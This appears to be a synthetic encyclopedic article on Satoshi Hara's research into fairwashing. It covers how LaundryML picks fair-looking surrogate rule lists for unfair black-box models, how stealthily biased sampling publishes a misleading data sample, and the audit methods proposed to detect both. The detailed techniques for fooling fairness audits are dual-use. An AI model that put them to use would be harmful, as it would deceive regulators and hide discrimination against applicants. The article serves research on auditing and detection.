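# Satoshi Hara on fairwashing and the limits of explainable AI

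## Satoshi Hara's work and the ideas behind fairness audits

Satoshi Hara is a Japanese machine learning researcher and a professor at the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo. He is best known for his work on explainable AI, which aims to make the decisions of machine learning models understandable to people, and on how dishonest organisations can misuse it. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019), which Hara co-wrote, showed that a company with an unfair model can produce a simple explanation that looks considerably fairer than the model itself. Hara and his co-authors named this practice fairwashing, meaning promoting the false perception that a model is fair. With other co-authors, he later obtained similar effects with a published sample of data, using a technique they named stealthily biased sampling, and with the scores that the popular method SHAP assigns to a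 model's input features. He has also tested explanations that nobody has tampered with, and his *Explainable AI and Its Reliability* (2025) reviews the main explanation methods and recent evidence that they may not always be reliable.

According to his University of Electro-Communications directory entry, *ﾊﾗ ｻﾄｼ*, Hara studied applied physics at Waseda University and computer science at the Tokyo Institute of Technology before taking a doctorate in engineering at Osaka University. He worked at IBM Research Tokyo from 2013 to 2016, then at the National Institute of Informatics. In September 2017 he returned to Osaka University, where he did most of his work on fairwashing. He has held his Tokyo post since May 2024. All 23 papers listed on his ML Anthology page, *Hara, Satoshi*, have co-authors. Much of his research is constructive. For example, *Explanation-guided Machine Learning Model Development*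 describes his four-year project that used explanations to help developers clean their training data and correct their models.

### What an explanation and an audit should prove

A lender might use a secret machine learning model to decide loan applications. A rejected applicant may ask why, and a regulator may ask whether the lender treats women and men alike, but neither can see how the model works. Such a model is called a black box. *機械学習モデルとユーザのコミュニケーション*, Hara's final report on a project about communication between models and their users, traces distrust of AI partly to this situation. According to the report, models sometimes make mistakes, and users who can find out neither the reason nor the remedy begin to suspect that the model's criteria are wrong.

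The lender could have built a model simple enough to read. If it did not, the remaining option is a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's decisions produced after training without changing the model. A global explanation covers the whole model, for example with a short decision tree that imitates the lender's decisions across all applicants. An explanation of a single decision covers one applicant, for example with a simple formula that matches the model for her and for people with similar files. Both explanations are surrogate models, which are simple, readable models that imitate the black-box model.

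How well it imitates is a matter of fidelity, the share of cases in which the surrogate gives the same decision as the black-box model. Write *b* for the black-box model, *c* for the surrogate and *X* for the group of people whose decisions need explaining. Aïvodji and colleagues define

$$\text{fidelity}(c) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{I}\big(c(x) = b(x)\big)$$

where the indicator 𝕀 equals 1 when the two decisions agree and 0 when they differ. A surrogate that agrees with the lender's model on 90 of 100 applicants has a fidelity of 0.9. For a single decision the measure shrinks to one comparison: fidelity is 1 if the surrogate gives that applicant the same answer as the model, and 0 otherwise. This is a low bar, since any rule that rejects a rejected applicant clears it.

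The regulator's question needs a different measure. Sex is here a sensitive attribute, a personal characteristic on which decisions should not depend. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

$$\text{gap} = \big|P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=1) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=0)\big|$$

with *ŷ* = 1 for an approved loan and *s* for the group. If 50 men and 50 women apply and the model approves 30 of the men and 15 of the women, the rates are 0.6 and 0.3 and the gap is 0.3. The formula takes no account of who would have repaid. Another common criterion, equalised odds, does look at outcomes, and requires equal rates of false positives and false negatives in both groups. Aïvodji and colleagues chose demographic parity because it picks up bias in the training data as well as bias that arises in learning, and they wanted a measure of overall unfairness.

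So the applicant is asking for proof of how the model decides, while the regulator is asking for proof that its decisions meet a standard, in this case a small gap. An explanation for the applicant has to be readable and accurately represent the decision process. In principle, an audit needs no explanation, because a regulator with a complete list of decisions and the sex of every applicant could compute the gap by counting.

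An auditor, an outside person or body that checks a model for unfairness with limited access to it, often lacks such a list. The sensitive attribute may be missing altogether. In JST's *機械学習における説明可能性・公平性・安全性への工学的取り組み* (2019), a Q&A record from a Japanese AI conference, one participant pointed out that legal limits on obtaining sensitive data can make it impossible to tell whether a model's results are independent of those data. The speaker suggested predicting the missing attribute from other data, as one researcher had done by estimating race from birth records. When asked who should do the checking, the speaker said they had not seen this discussed but thought either a certification company or the developer could do it.

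The auditor therefore depends on whatever the lender provides, and the law is vague about what that must be. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires explanations for model decisions that significantly affect individuals, but regulators have not said precisely what makes an explanation valid. Aïvodji and colleagues regard this as a loophole for dishonest companies. They describe a company that fears an audit and shows the auditor, who may be an outside body or the users themselves, a surrogate instead of the model. An auditor who sees a readable rule with high fidelity and a small gap will be inclined to conclude that the model has a small gap too. That conclusion would be reasonable if a model had only one good simplification. Hara had already spent several years on evidence that a dataset usually has more than one good model.

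### Listing the models that fit

The evidence came from feature selection, the task of finding the few variables in a dataset that matter for a prediction. A standard tool is the Lasso, a form of linear regression that chooses a vector of weights β to minimise

$$L(\beta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X\beta - y\rVert_2^2 + \rho\lVert\beta\rVert_1$$

Here *X* is the table of data and *y* the outcomes to predict. The first term measures the prediction error, and the second adds a charge, at rate ρ, for the total size of the weights. The charge pushes most weights to exactly zero, and analysts read the features that survive as the relevant ones. But the Lasso can drop a feature that matters, and an expert who expected to see it will not trust the result. Hara and Maehara (2016), in *Finding Alternate Features in Lasso*, began with single swaps, looking for features that could replace the ones the Lasso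 had selected. A year later they moved on to whole solutions. Hara and Maehara (2017), in *Enumerate Lasso Solutions for Feature Selection*, gave a procedure that lists solutions with different features, best first:

1. Solve the problem with every feature available, and put the solution on a waiting list.
2. Take the best solution off the waiting list and report it, unless it repeats an earlier one.
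3. For each feature that this solution uses, delete that feature from those available, solve again, and put the result on the waiting list.
4. Return to step 2, and stop after a chosen number of solutions.

The scheme adapts a general method that E. L. Lawler published in 1972, and it is correct for two reasons. Deleting a feature that a solution does not use leaves the solution unchanged, so the procedure only needs to try deleting features that the solution uses. A search with fewer features also cannot find a better solution than the search it came from, so the best entry on the waiting list is always the best remaining solution. Some bookkeeping prevents the procedure from trying the same set of features twice.

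A lender's analyst might predict repayment from income, savings and missed payments. The best solution might use income and missed payments and have an objective value of 10.0, where lower is better. Without income, the best solution would use savings and missed payments and score 10.1. Without missed payments, it would use income and savings and score 14. The second model on the list would therefore be the one with savings and missed payments. Its objective value is 1% worse than the first model's, but it would give readers a different idea of what repayment depends on.

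Real data can allow more good solutions than that. Hara and Maehara used 216,130 genetic features to predict the activity of a gene related to flowering in the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*, with 134 samples for training and 33 for testing. The first 50 solutions all had objective values within 0.05% of the best, and their test errors differed from that of the best by at most 2%. Solutions after the thirtieth predicted the test samples better than the optimum did. The 34th dropped eight of the optimum's 45 features and added two, for a total of 39. Hara and Maehara had adjusted the procedure to skip solutions that differ only in a feature with a tiny weight, so these were not trivial variants.

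A second experiment, on newsgroup messages about IBM-compatible and Macintosh hardware, makes the swaps easier to follow. The optimal solution used 39 of 11,648 words to tell the two groups apart. In other solutions, "drive" replaced "bios", and "040" and "clock" replaced the Macintosh model names "quadra" and "centris". The replacements related to the same machines as the original words, and test error rose by no more than 4% across the 50 solutions.

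In *Multiple Equivalent Solutions for the Lasso*, Pantazis and Tsamardinos (2017) independently found multiple equivalent solutions in real datasets and called it misleading to give domain experts only one of them. The number of solutions depends heavily on how much the features overlap. *Convex Hull Approximation of Nearly Optimal Lasso Solutions* (2018), a follow-up to the enumeration work, notes that when some features are highly correlated, the enumeration procedure returns all their combinations, so the number of nearly optimal solutions grows exponentially and a complete list is infeasible.

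Hara and Maehara proved that, under conditions weaker than the ordinary Lasso needs, a long enough list of solutions will contain one with the true features. They added that the procedure cannot identify which one it is. Choosing a solution from the list requires another criterion, and they suggested test error or ease of interpretation.

### From features to rules

Hara and Ishihata (2018), in *Approximate and Exact Enumeration of Rule Models*, extended the procedure to models made of if-then rules, which suit explanations because people can read them directly. In a rule list, the first rule whose condition fits a person determines the outcome, and a default covers everyone left over. In a rule set, meeting any one of the rules is enough. The procedure now deletes a condition, such as "more than three prior offences", instead of a feature. For rule lists, Hara and Ishihata solved each round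 with CORELS, an existing algorithm that finds the list with the highest accuracy after a fixed deduction for every rule. For rule sets, they could use a fast approximate solver, and they proved that the resulting ranking of models is then wrong by no more than the solver's margin of error.

They tried this on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal histories used to predict who will reoffend within two years. One rule list predicted reoffending for men with any juvenile crime and for anyone with more than three prior offences. A rule set from the same data kept the condition on prior offences but replaced the other with men whose current charge is a felony. The rule set therefore predicts that a man facing his first felony charge, with no juvenile record, will reoffend, while the rule list predicts that he won't. Within each type of model, the first few models listed had test accuracy comparable to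 the best.

In a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms, Hara and Ishihata looked for sets of up to four rules that describe the poisonous ones, and four different sets tied at the maximum score of exactly one. The score is the share of poisonous mushrooms in the training data that the rules match. It does not count false alarms, which Hara and Ishihata had limited beforehand by admitting only rules that were right for more than 90% of the training mushrooms they matched.

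On COMPAS, the search for rule lists ended after 40 models because the waiting list was empty. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) presents a faster method that enumerated 23,354 rule lists with the same deduction per rule, while the older approach ran out of time after its first 40. The larger total includes poor models as well as good ones, so it is not a count of near-ties. Researchers now use the term "Rashomon set" for the models that score within a chosen threshold. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) states that listing the whole Rashomon set for rule sets is #P-hard, among the hardest counting problems, and that even an approximate count is hard.

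Hara and Ishihata offered the variety as a benefit. Users could pick the model that agrees best with their knowledge of the task, and scientists could treat the alternatives as hypotheses. They left open how to find a good model among so many, since checking them all would exhaust the user. But the procedure works just as well for someone with an interest in the answer. Let the lender run the search on the decisions of its own secret model instead of on past repayments, and every entry on the list becomes a surrogate. With the 100 applicants from before, the list might include these two rules (the figures are invented):

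| | Men approved (of 50) | Women approved (of 50) | Demographic parity gap | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret model | 30 | 15 | 0.3 | – |
| Rule A: long employment | 35 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Rule B: no missed payments | 25 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Each rule disagrees with the model about ten people. Rule A approves five men the model rejects and rejects five women the model approves, and Rule B does the reverse. In groups of 50, each disagreement can move the gap by 0.02, so ten can move it by 0.2 in either direction without changing fidelity. A lender that shows the auditor Rule B can truthfully report that the rule matches the model nine times out of ten. LaundryML, the algorithm in the 2019 fairwashing paper, searches for such rules by adding unfairness to the quantity it minimises.

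## How an unfair model can be given a fair-looking explanation

LaundryML needs a group of people whose decisions the company has to explain, for example customers who have complained together. Aïvodji and colleagues call them the suing group. Using the secret model's decisions about these people, LaundryML searches for the rule list *c* with the lowest value of

$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{misclassification}(c) + \beta\cdot\text{unfairness}(c) + \lambda K$$

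Misclassification is one minus the rule list's fidelity. Unfairness is the demographic parity gap of the rule list, not of the model. *K* is the number of rules, and λ is a fixed penalty for each rule, which keeps the list short enough to read. The weight β, between 0 and 1, sets how much fidelity the company will give up for a smaller gap. At β = 0 the gap has no effect on the search, while at β = 0.9 a point of unfairness counts nine times as much as a point of misclassification. Hara's enumeration procedure then finds the next-best rule lists, and the company picks the one that suits it.

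Suppose a lender's model approves 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women. Two rule lists of equal length imitate it (the figures are invented, and the objective leaves out the charge for length):

| | Men approved | Women approved | Gap | Fidelity | Objective at β = 0.1 | Objective at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret model | 300 | 200 | 0.2 | – | – | – |
| Even-handed list | 295 | 205 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.063 | 0.115 |
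| Convenient list | 250 | 250 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.050 |

The even-handed list gets 5% of the model's approvals and 5% of its rejections wrong, for both sexes. The convenient list rejects 50 men whom the model approved and approves 50 women whom it rejected. The search selects the even-handed list when β is 0.1 and the convenient one when β is 0.5.

Hiding a gap lowers fidelity even less when the disadvantaged group is small. If the model approved 540 of 900 men and 40 of 100 women, the gap would again be 0.2, but a rule that approved 20 more women would erase it with 98% fidelity. If a model approves only one applicant in ten, a rule that rejects everybody has 90% fidelity and no gap.

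Aïvodji and colleagues call it fairwashing when a surrogate has high fidelity and is significantly less unfair than the model, but neither they nor the law they discuss sets a threshold for either. Some legal scholars even deny that the General Data Protection Regulation creates a right to an explanation. Seven years later, in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) still saw no consensus on how to assess the quality of an explanation, although by then the EU's AI Act also required explainability in high-stakes uses.

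### Results on census and criminal records

Aïvodji and colleagues tried LaundryML on two datasets known for their bias. Adult Income holds 32,561 records from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, with sex as the sensitive attribute. ProPublica Recidivism is the COMPAS data under another name, with race as the sensitive attribute. For each dataset they trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees and is too large to read, and applied it to a separate suing group. They ran LaundryML with 12 combinations of β and λ and listed 50 models each time. Among the rule lists with at most half the model's gap, they chose the one with the highest fidelity:

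| | Model's gap | Surrogate's gap | Surrogate's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 0.908 |
| ProPublica Recidivism | 0.17 | 0.080 | 0.748 |

They also ran FairML, an auditing tool that ranks a model's inputs by their influence on its output. On Adult Income, being male ranked second for the model and last for its surrogate. On ProPublica Recidivism, being white ranked fifth for the model and thirteenth for its surrogate. FairML described the surrogates correctly, but an auditor who ran it only on the surrogate would get a second reassuring result that was no more informative about the model than the first.

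The surrogate misstates the model's decision for one person in eleven on Adult Income, but for about one in four on ProPublica Recidivism, where its fidelity is 0.748. A man whom the model marked as a likely reoffender may receive a rule list that classifies him as low risk. This doesn't help him understand what counted against him, but it gives him written evidence that the explanation is wrong. Because about one person in four could notice such an error, 0.748 is hard to call high fidelity, and the ProPublica Recidivism result is much weaker evidence for fairwashing than the Adult Income result.

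A company that answers complaints one at a time has an easier task, since the surrogate only has to match the model for the person complaining. Aïvodji and colleagues looked at 2,634 women in Adult Income and 285 Black people in ProPublica Recidivism who had received unfavourable decisions. In each case the model showed a gap above 0.05 among the tenth of the suing group most similar to that person. LaundryML searched for a rule list that gave the person the same answer as the model and had the smallest gap among those neighbours. It found a matching list for 92.9% of the women with β at 0.1, and for all of them with β at 0.9, where the gap was always zero. On ProPublica Recidivism it found a match for everyone at every setting, with at most half the model's gap. None of these people could tell from their own decision that anything was wrong, and they would have to compare explanations with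 one another to find out.

### A second group of people, or a newer model

In the 2019 experiments, fidelity was slightly lower for people outside the suing group. This suggested that one could catch a false explanation by testing it on people the company did not know about. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, again including Hara, tested this idea in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) and found that it mostly does not work.

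They added records of 41,175 customers of a Portuguese bank (Bank Marketing, with age as the sensitive attribute) and 29,986 Taiwanese credit card users (Default Credit, with sex as the sensitive attribute). The black-box models were random forests, neural networks, and AdaBoost and XGBoost, which both build a strong model out of many weak ones. They set a ceiling ε on unfairness, instead of weighting it with β, and looked for the surrogate with the least disagreement under that ceiling. They repeated this for 300 values of ε to find the best fidelity they could reach at each level of unfairness.

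The surrogates were rule lists, decision trees and logistic regressions, which add up weighted features. Logistic regressions with less than half the model's unfairness had a fidelity above 92% on Adult Income, 96% on Bank Marketing, 81% on COMPAS and 90% on Default Credit. This held for demographic parity and for three measures based on error rates. Surrogates trained without a limit on unfairness were only slightly more faithful. The Default Credit result is weaker evidence because the models there had demographic parity gaps of only 0.02 to 0.03, so halving them hid very little. The largest gaps, 0.24 to 0.28, were on COMPAS, where fidelity was also lowest.

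Aïvodji and colleagues then applied the surrogates to a second group that was not used to build them. Fidelity and unfairness were similar to those in the suing group, and only a fraction of the surrogates lost much fidelity. This is because a surrogate is a general rule, not a list of exceptions for particular people. The company trains it under a fairness limit, and it carries over to similar people as any trained model does. Both groups were drawn at random from the same dataset, which makes this outcome more likely, so an auditor who could test a different population might see more failures. But a company could also use training methods designed to keep a model fair on new data.

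An explanation tailored to one model can still fit after the company replaces that model. Aïvodji and colleagues built surrogates for one kind of model and compared them with the other three. On Adult Income, they limited the surrogates' difference in false positive rates between women and men to 0.05. A surrogate built for the neural network matched its predictions 95% of the time, and matched those of the AdaBoost, random forest and XGBoost models 94%, 95% and 93% of the time. Models trained on the same records for the same task agree about most people, so a surrogate that is close to one is usually close to the others. Some combinations failed to transfer, and a real update would often bring new training data, which this experiment did not include. Where an explanation still fits, the company can reuse it for later complaints.

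Since fidelity was a poor guide, they proposed measuring how much room a company has to mislead. They fix a level of fidelity, consider all the surrogates that reach it (a Rashomon set), and find the smallest and largest gap among them. If the whole range lies close to the model's own gap, no surrogate that faithful can hide the unfairness. If the range extends to zero, the company can choose a surrogate that looks fair. In the lender example, a surrogate with 90% fidelity could arithmetically have any gap from 0 to 0.4, and the method finds how much of that range actual surrogates can reach. The range was wider on Adult Income than on COMPAS, in line with the earlier results. A wide range means that a company had the opportunity to mislead, but an auditor would need other evidence to show that it did.

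### Comparing the surrogate's errors

Aïvodji and colleagues suspected that false explanations might still leave a trace, such as low fidelity for particular subgroups. In 2022 Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable*, turned a similar idea into a test called FRAUD-Detect. Aïvodji and Gambs were on this team, but Hara was not. The test has four steps:

1. Among the people the model approved, find the share in each group whom the surrogate also approves.
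2. Among the people the model rejected, find the share in each group whom the surrogate approves.
3. Combine these rates and their complements into one divergence score, which is zero when the two groups have the same rates.
4. Report fairwashing if the score exceeds a chosen threshold.

The lender's even-handed list approves 95% of the people the model approved and 5% of those the model rejected, for both men and women, so its score is zero. The convenient list approves 83% of the men and 100% of the women the model approved. It also approves none of the men and 17% of the women the model rejected.

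The test looks at errors because a smaller gap does not by itself prove dishonesty. Write *T* for the first rate and *F* for the second. If both are the same in each group, then

$$\text{surrogate's gap} = \text{model's gap} \times (T - F)$$

For the even-handed list this gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. An honest but imperfect surrogate will therefore slightly understate the gap. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues concluded that nobody can completely eliminate fairwashing while the underlying model is unfair, and that the auditor must set the threshold high enough to allow for honest error.

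On three datasets the score generally rose as the surrogate's gap shrank. For decision trees that explained a random forest on COMPAS, halving the gap quadrupled the score. A harder test was to assume that the company knows about the score and looks for the fairest surrogate that will pass. On COMPAS, an AdaBoost model had a gap of 0.214. With a threshold of 0.2, a surrogate with no gap went undetected, and with a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap that could pass was 0.107. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues regard this as robust, but the company has still halved the apparent unfairness, which was the standard for a successful result in 2019. An auditor can't easily be stricter, because even a threshold of 0.1 would catch many surrogates with only slight fairwashing. Logistic regressions of that kind averaged 0.101 for these models. On Bank Marketing, the score did not distinguish slight from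 heavy fairwashing in decision trees for AdaBoost models, which averaged 0.035 and 0.034 respectively.

FRAUD-Detect also requires the model's decisions and the sensitive attribute for everyone in the suing group. An auditor with that data can already find the model's gap in that group by counting, so the test is useful for deciding whether the company's explanation misled people.

### Checking the answers and the procedure

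Counting only works if the decisions are genuine, and a company can return false answers to an auditor's test applications. *Mitigating fairwashing using Two-Source Audits* (2023) proposes comparing the company's answers with a second source that the auditor trusts. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculated that with 400 test cases split evenly between two groups, changing two answers can hide 0.01 of the gap. In their scheme, the company must first answer a much larger set of cases, and the auditor then retrieves some of the answers through a cryptographic method that hides which ones were chosen. To hide the gap, the company must now falsify answers throughout the larger set, and it risks changing one that the auditor already knows. With 50 known answers, the calculated chance of catching a company that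 hides half of its racial gap on COMPAS rose from 68% to 90%. On a hate speech dataset with a tiny gap and one very small group, it rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho tested which resources help an auditor most. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and sometimes swapped a classifier's answer for its answer to a different case. Auditing programs that saw only yes-or-no answers detected the swaps no better than chance, and access to the classifiers' internals helped most. For estimating a fairness gap from genuine answers, more test cases helped more than deeper access. The classifiers had only five inputs and the study did not cover surrogates, but the results suggest that an auditor needs less access to measure unfairness than to establish that the answers are real.

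Other researchers want to fix the method of explanation in advance. *ExpProof* (2025) uses cryptographic proofs to show that a company applies the same model to everyone and computes its explanations with a predefined algorithm, while the model stays secret. A lender required to provide these proofs could not pass off LaundryML's output as that of a standard method. Hinns and colleagues also favour fixed procedures, after studying explanations that tell people what change would have reversed a decision. In their example, a lender tells a rejected woman that she needed €10,000 more income and two more years of work, but not that being a man would have been enough. Even auditors with full access to the procedure had great difficulty detecting this kind of selection, because the ordinary variation between valid explanations was often larger than the effect of picking a convenient one.

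### Using a readable model from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. Fairwashing strengthens her case. When the rule list is itself the model, any gap it shows between groups is the gap that applicants experience. A lender that searches hundreds of rule lists and uses the fairest one to make decisions makes those decisions fairer, whereas the same search for a surrogate changes only what the auditor sees. Cheating also becomes easier to prove. A surrogate with 90% fidelity may contradict one decision in ten without raising suspicion, but if a lender says it decides by a published rule, a single decision that breaks the rule is evidence against it.

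The fairwashing results weaken the usual objection to readable models, which is that they are less accurate. A surrogate with 96% fidelity differs from the black-box model on four people in 100, so it can be at most four percentage points less accurate. A bank that offers such a surrogate as its explanation could have used it to make the decisions with little loss of accuracy. The objection is stronger for COMPAS, where fidelity was 81% and the surrogate could be up to 19 points less accurate, although the black-box models there were right only 67% or 68% of the time. Companies may also resist readable models because publishing a rule reveals what they regard as a trade secret.

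Even with a readable model, a company could manipulate an audit by trying many models and choosing one that looks fair on the records it expects the auditor to use but isn't fair to later applicants. According to *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026), this selection can stay hidden at most levels of auditing, because retraining the chosen model from the same code and data reproduces it exactly. The paper suggests that companies register their plan for choosing a model beforehand, so that auditors with access to the code and data can check whether they followed it.

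## How a published data sample can hide unfair decisions

A company can also try to prove that its decisions are fair by publishing evidence about them instead of explaining them. The simplest evidence is a single figure, such as a demographic parity gap of 0.02 that a lender gets by running a standard auditing tool on its own records, but nobody outside could tell whether the lender had made it up. The lender could instead publish its model or every decision it has made, but that would raise problems of privacy and confidentiality. In *Discrete Optimization Unit*, a poster on his research group's work, Hara's co-author Maehara describes a random sample of decisions as a compromise that looks good at first sight. Organisations often do something similar, and statistical theory guarantees that a truly random sample will usually have about the same gap as the full data.

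The guarantee fails if the company chooses the sample. In *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019) concluded that in practice outsiders mostly would not notice the bias. Every record and decision in such a sample is genuine, but the company deceives outsiders by leaving out other records.

### Quotas that leave few traces

The simplest false sample uses quotas. Maehara gives the example of an entrance exam that 100 men and 10 women pass. If the school publishes equal numbers of passes and failures for each sex, the sample shows no gap between men's and women's pass rates. But it no longer resembles the people who took the exam, and anyone with statistics on the applicants or the enrolled students can see the mismatch. Quotas can also distort the distribution of ages, postcodes and any other trait that differs between those who passed and those who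 failed.

Fukuchi and colleagues therefore looked for the sample that meets the quotas and otherwise departs as little as possible from the full data. They measured the departure by the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. If a tenth of the applicants in one dataset would have to earn €2,000 more to reproduce the other, and everyone else could stay put, the distance is €200 per applicant. Stealthily biased sampling solves

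$$\min_{\mu,\,\pi}\ \sum_{i,j} d(x_i, x_j)\,\pi_{ij}$$

Here *d* is the difference between two records, and π is how much weight moves from one to the other. In an honest sample of *K* out of *N* records, every record has the same weight, *K*/*N*. The false weights μ must add up to a fixed quota for each combination of group and decision. These quotas make the sample look fair, and minimising the distance makes it resemble an honest sample. Fukuchi and colleagues showed that this is a minimum-cost flow problem, a standard type with fast algorithms. Their program took a few seconds on datasets of up to a few thousand records.

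### The loan example

In their loan example, income is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and applicants fall into two groups of about equal size. The lender approves people in the first group if their income is above 0.5 and people in the second if it is above 0.3. The approval rates are therefore 50% and 70%, a gap of 20 percentage points. The lender publishes 200 of 1,000 records, aiming for 60 approvals and 40 refusals in each group, which would make both approval rates 60% and remove the gap from the published data.

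The detector in this experiment has 200 other records, drawn honestly, which give each person's group and income but not the lender's decision. It applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the income level at which the shares of people at or below it differ most between two datasets:

$$D = \sup_x \left|F_1(x) - F_2(x)\right|$$

The quotas should make *D* about 0.1 in each group. In the first group, half of all applicants have an income of at most 0.5, but only 40 of the 100 published records do. In the second, 30% of applicants have an income of at most 0.3, compared with 40 of the 100 published records. Because income alone determines the decision, choosing different records cannot make the underlying shift smaller. The lender avoids detection because the sample is small. With *n* records in each of the two samples compared, a test at the 5% level needs a difference of about 1.36√(2/*n*),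 which is 0.19 for 100 records and falls to 0.1 at about 370. The two groups' shifts also run in opposite directions, so they can cancel when the detector is applied to everyone's income together.

A common approval rate of 60% splits the distortion evenly. At 50%, the first group would need no change but the second would shift by 0.2, which is just enough for the test to detect. The experimental results matched this calculation. Over 100 repetitions, 60% was the only rate at which the tests on all incomes and on each group rejected the sample about 5% of the time, as they would an honest sample. Samples that met the same quotas without minimising the distance failed the group tests more often.

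A lender whose decisions are partly random has far more freedom to hide unfairness. Fukuchi and colleagues also simulated a lender that was more likely to approve people with higher incomes, and samples that showed any common approval rate between 25% and 95% went undetected. Most income levels include both approved and refused applicants, so the lender can choose which of them to publish without changing the distribution of incomes. An auditor who knows only a few of the facts behind real decisions may face a similar problem, because people who look alike on those facts will have received different decisions.

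### What the theorem covers

Fukuchi and colleagues also tried to prove that such samples are hard to detect. They imagine a game in which the company flips a coin and publishes either an honest or a biased sample of *K* records, and the detector guesses which. The detector's advantage is the amount by which its chance of guessing correctly differs from one half. Their Theorem 4 gives an upper limit:

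$$\text{advantage} \le \frac{K^{1/r}\,W(\mu^K,\nu^K)}{C^{1/r}} + 4K!\left(\frac{1+\mathrm{TV}(\kappa,\kappa')}{K}\right)^{K}$$

*W* is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of biased samples, μᴷ, and honest ones, νᴷ. TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between the honest shares κ of each combination of group and decision and the biased shares κ′. The second term quickly becomes negligible as *K* grows, so a smaller Wasserstein distance means a lower limit. The theorem assumes that the data are not too concentrated, meaning that for some constants *C* and *r*, no interval of radius ε holds more than a fraction (ε/*C*)ʳ of them. It also assumes that the detector's threshold is at least (*C*/*K*)^(1/*r*)/2.

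The result covers only the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on a single numerical feature, applied by a detector who knows the true distribution. Fukuchi and colleagues infer that any realistic detector would do worse because they would know less. That is plausible for a detector using the same test, but it doesn't follow for other tests.

The bound as printed also has a problem. It defines the distance between two samples as the difference between their closest pair of matched records, so large samples from overlapping distributions almost always count as nearly identical. In the loan example, the bound would shrink towards zero as the sample grew, but with 10,000 records from one group, the test would find a shift of 0.1 almost every time. The theorem helps explain why Fukuchi and colleagues chose to minimise the Wasserstein distance, but the claim that the samples are hard to detect has to rest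 on their experiments.

### Criminal risk scores and incomes

For COMPAS, they used the real risk scores of 5,278 defendants in Broward County, Florida, which tend to be higher for Black than for white defendants. They set aside 1,278 records for the detector and chose 2,000 of the other 4,000 for publication. They repeated this 100 times with different splits. In the false samples, roughly equal shares of Black and white defendants had medium or high scores. When that share was 60%, the false samples were as close to the detector's records as random samples were, but samples based on quotas alone were further away.

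The Adult experiment used 10,000 records to train a model, 20,000 for it to classify and 18,842 as the detector's reference data. The published sample again had 2,000 records. Fukuchi and colleagues report similar success with a logistic regression and a random forest. Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, later reran the Adult code with newer software libraries and printed both sets of figures:

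| Published sample | Gap | Distance from reference data, original run | Distance, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.18 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| Quotas only | 0.02 | 23.9 | 23.2 |
| Stealthily biased | 0.07 | 23.6 | 24.1 |

Stealthily biased sampling removed more than half the gap, but simple quotas removed more. It was slightly closer to the reference data than simple quotas in the original run, but further away in the rerun. Within each sex, its distances were nearer than those of simple quotas to the distances of a random sample in both runs. On these figures, its advantage over simple quotas is modest.

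The detector in both experiments was also weak. Fukuchi and colleagues found that the usual statistical tests on several features at once had very little power, so their detector compared Wasserstein distances, the same quantity the company had minimised. A detector that measured something else might have done better.

### Larger datasets

The original method's running time grows roughly with the number of records to the power of 2.5, so ten times as many records take about 300 times as long. Fukuchi and colleagues found it impractical to solve the full problem for 10,000 records or more. For the Adult dataset, they instead averaged the solutions for many smaller subsets. Yamamoto and Hara (2025) introduced a faster method, FastSBS, in *Fast Stealthily Biased Sampling Using Sliced Wasserstein Distance*. The sliced distance projects the records onto lines and compares them along each line,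 where sorting is enough to find the least movement. Each step of FastSBS takes nearly linear time. On large datasets it was about ten times as fast as the original method, and the false samples were of similar quality. The paper won the Best Paper Award at the 2024 Asian Conference on Machine Learning, according to Osaka University's *Best Paper Award of ACML 2024 (Yudai YAMAMOTO)*.

Yamamoto and Hara conclude that people should consider the possibility of manipulation in a dataset of any size. Computing time no longer prevents the manipulation of large datasets, but a given distortion is still easier to find in a large published sample, as the loan example shows. A company with millions of records can deceive more easily if it publishes a few hundred of them than if it has to publish a hundred thousand.

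### A supervisor with the full data

Lafargue and colleagues gave the detector much more information. An auditor sees only the company's sample, but a supervisory authority can later demand the full dataset, including the decisions, and check whether the sample was representative. It uses seven tests based on four measures of the difference between two distributions: the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the Wasserstein distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how often each combination of values occurs. For most of these tests, the supervisor draws many random samples of the same size and checks whether the company's sample is further from the full data than 95% of them.

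They measured fairness by the disparate impact ratio, the lower group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the higher group's. American guidelines on hiring commonly treat 0.8 as the minimum. On seven datasets with ratios well below that, Lafargue and colleagues tried several ways of building a false sample, some of which altered records as well as selecting them. They then looked for the highest ratio that could pass all seven tests:

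| Dataset | True ratio | Highest undetected, 10% sample | Highest undetected, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (US census) | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Adult | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
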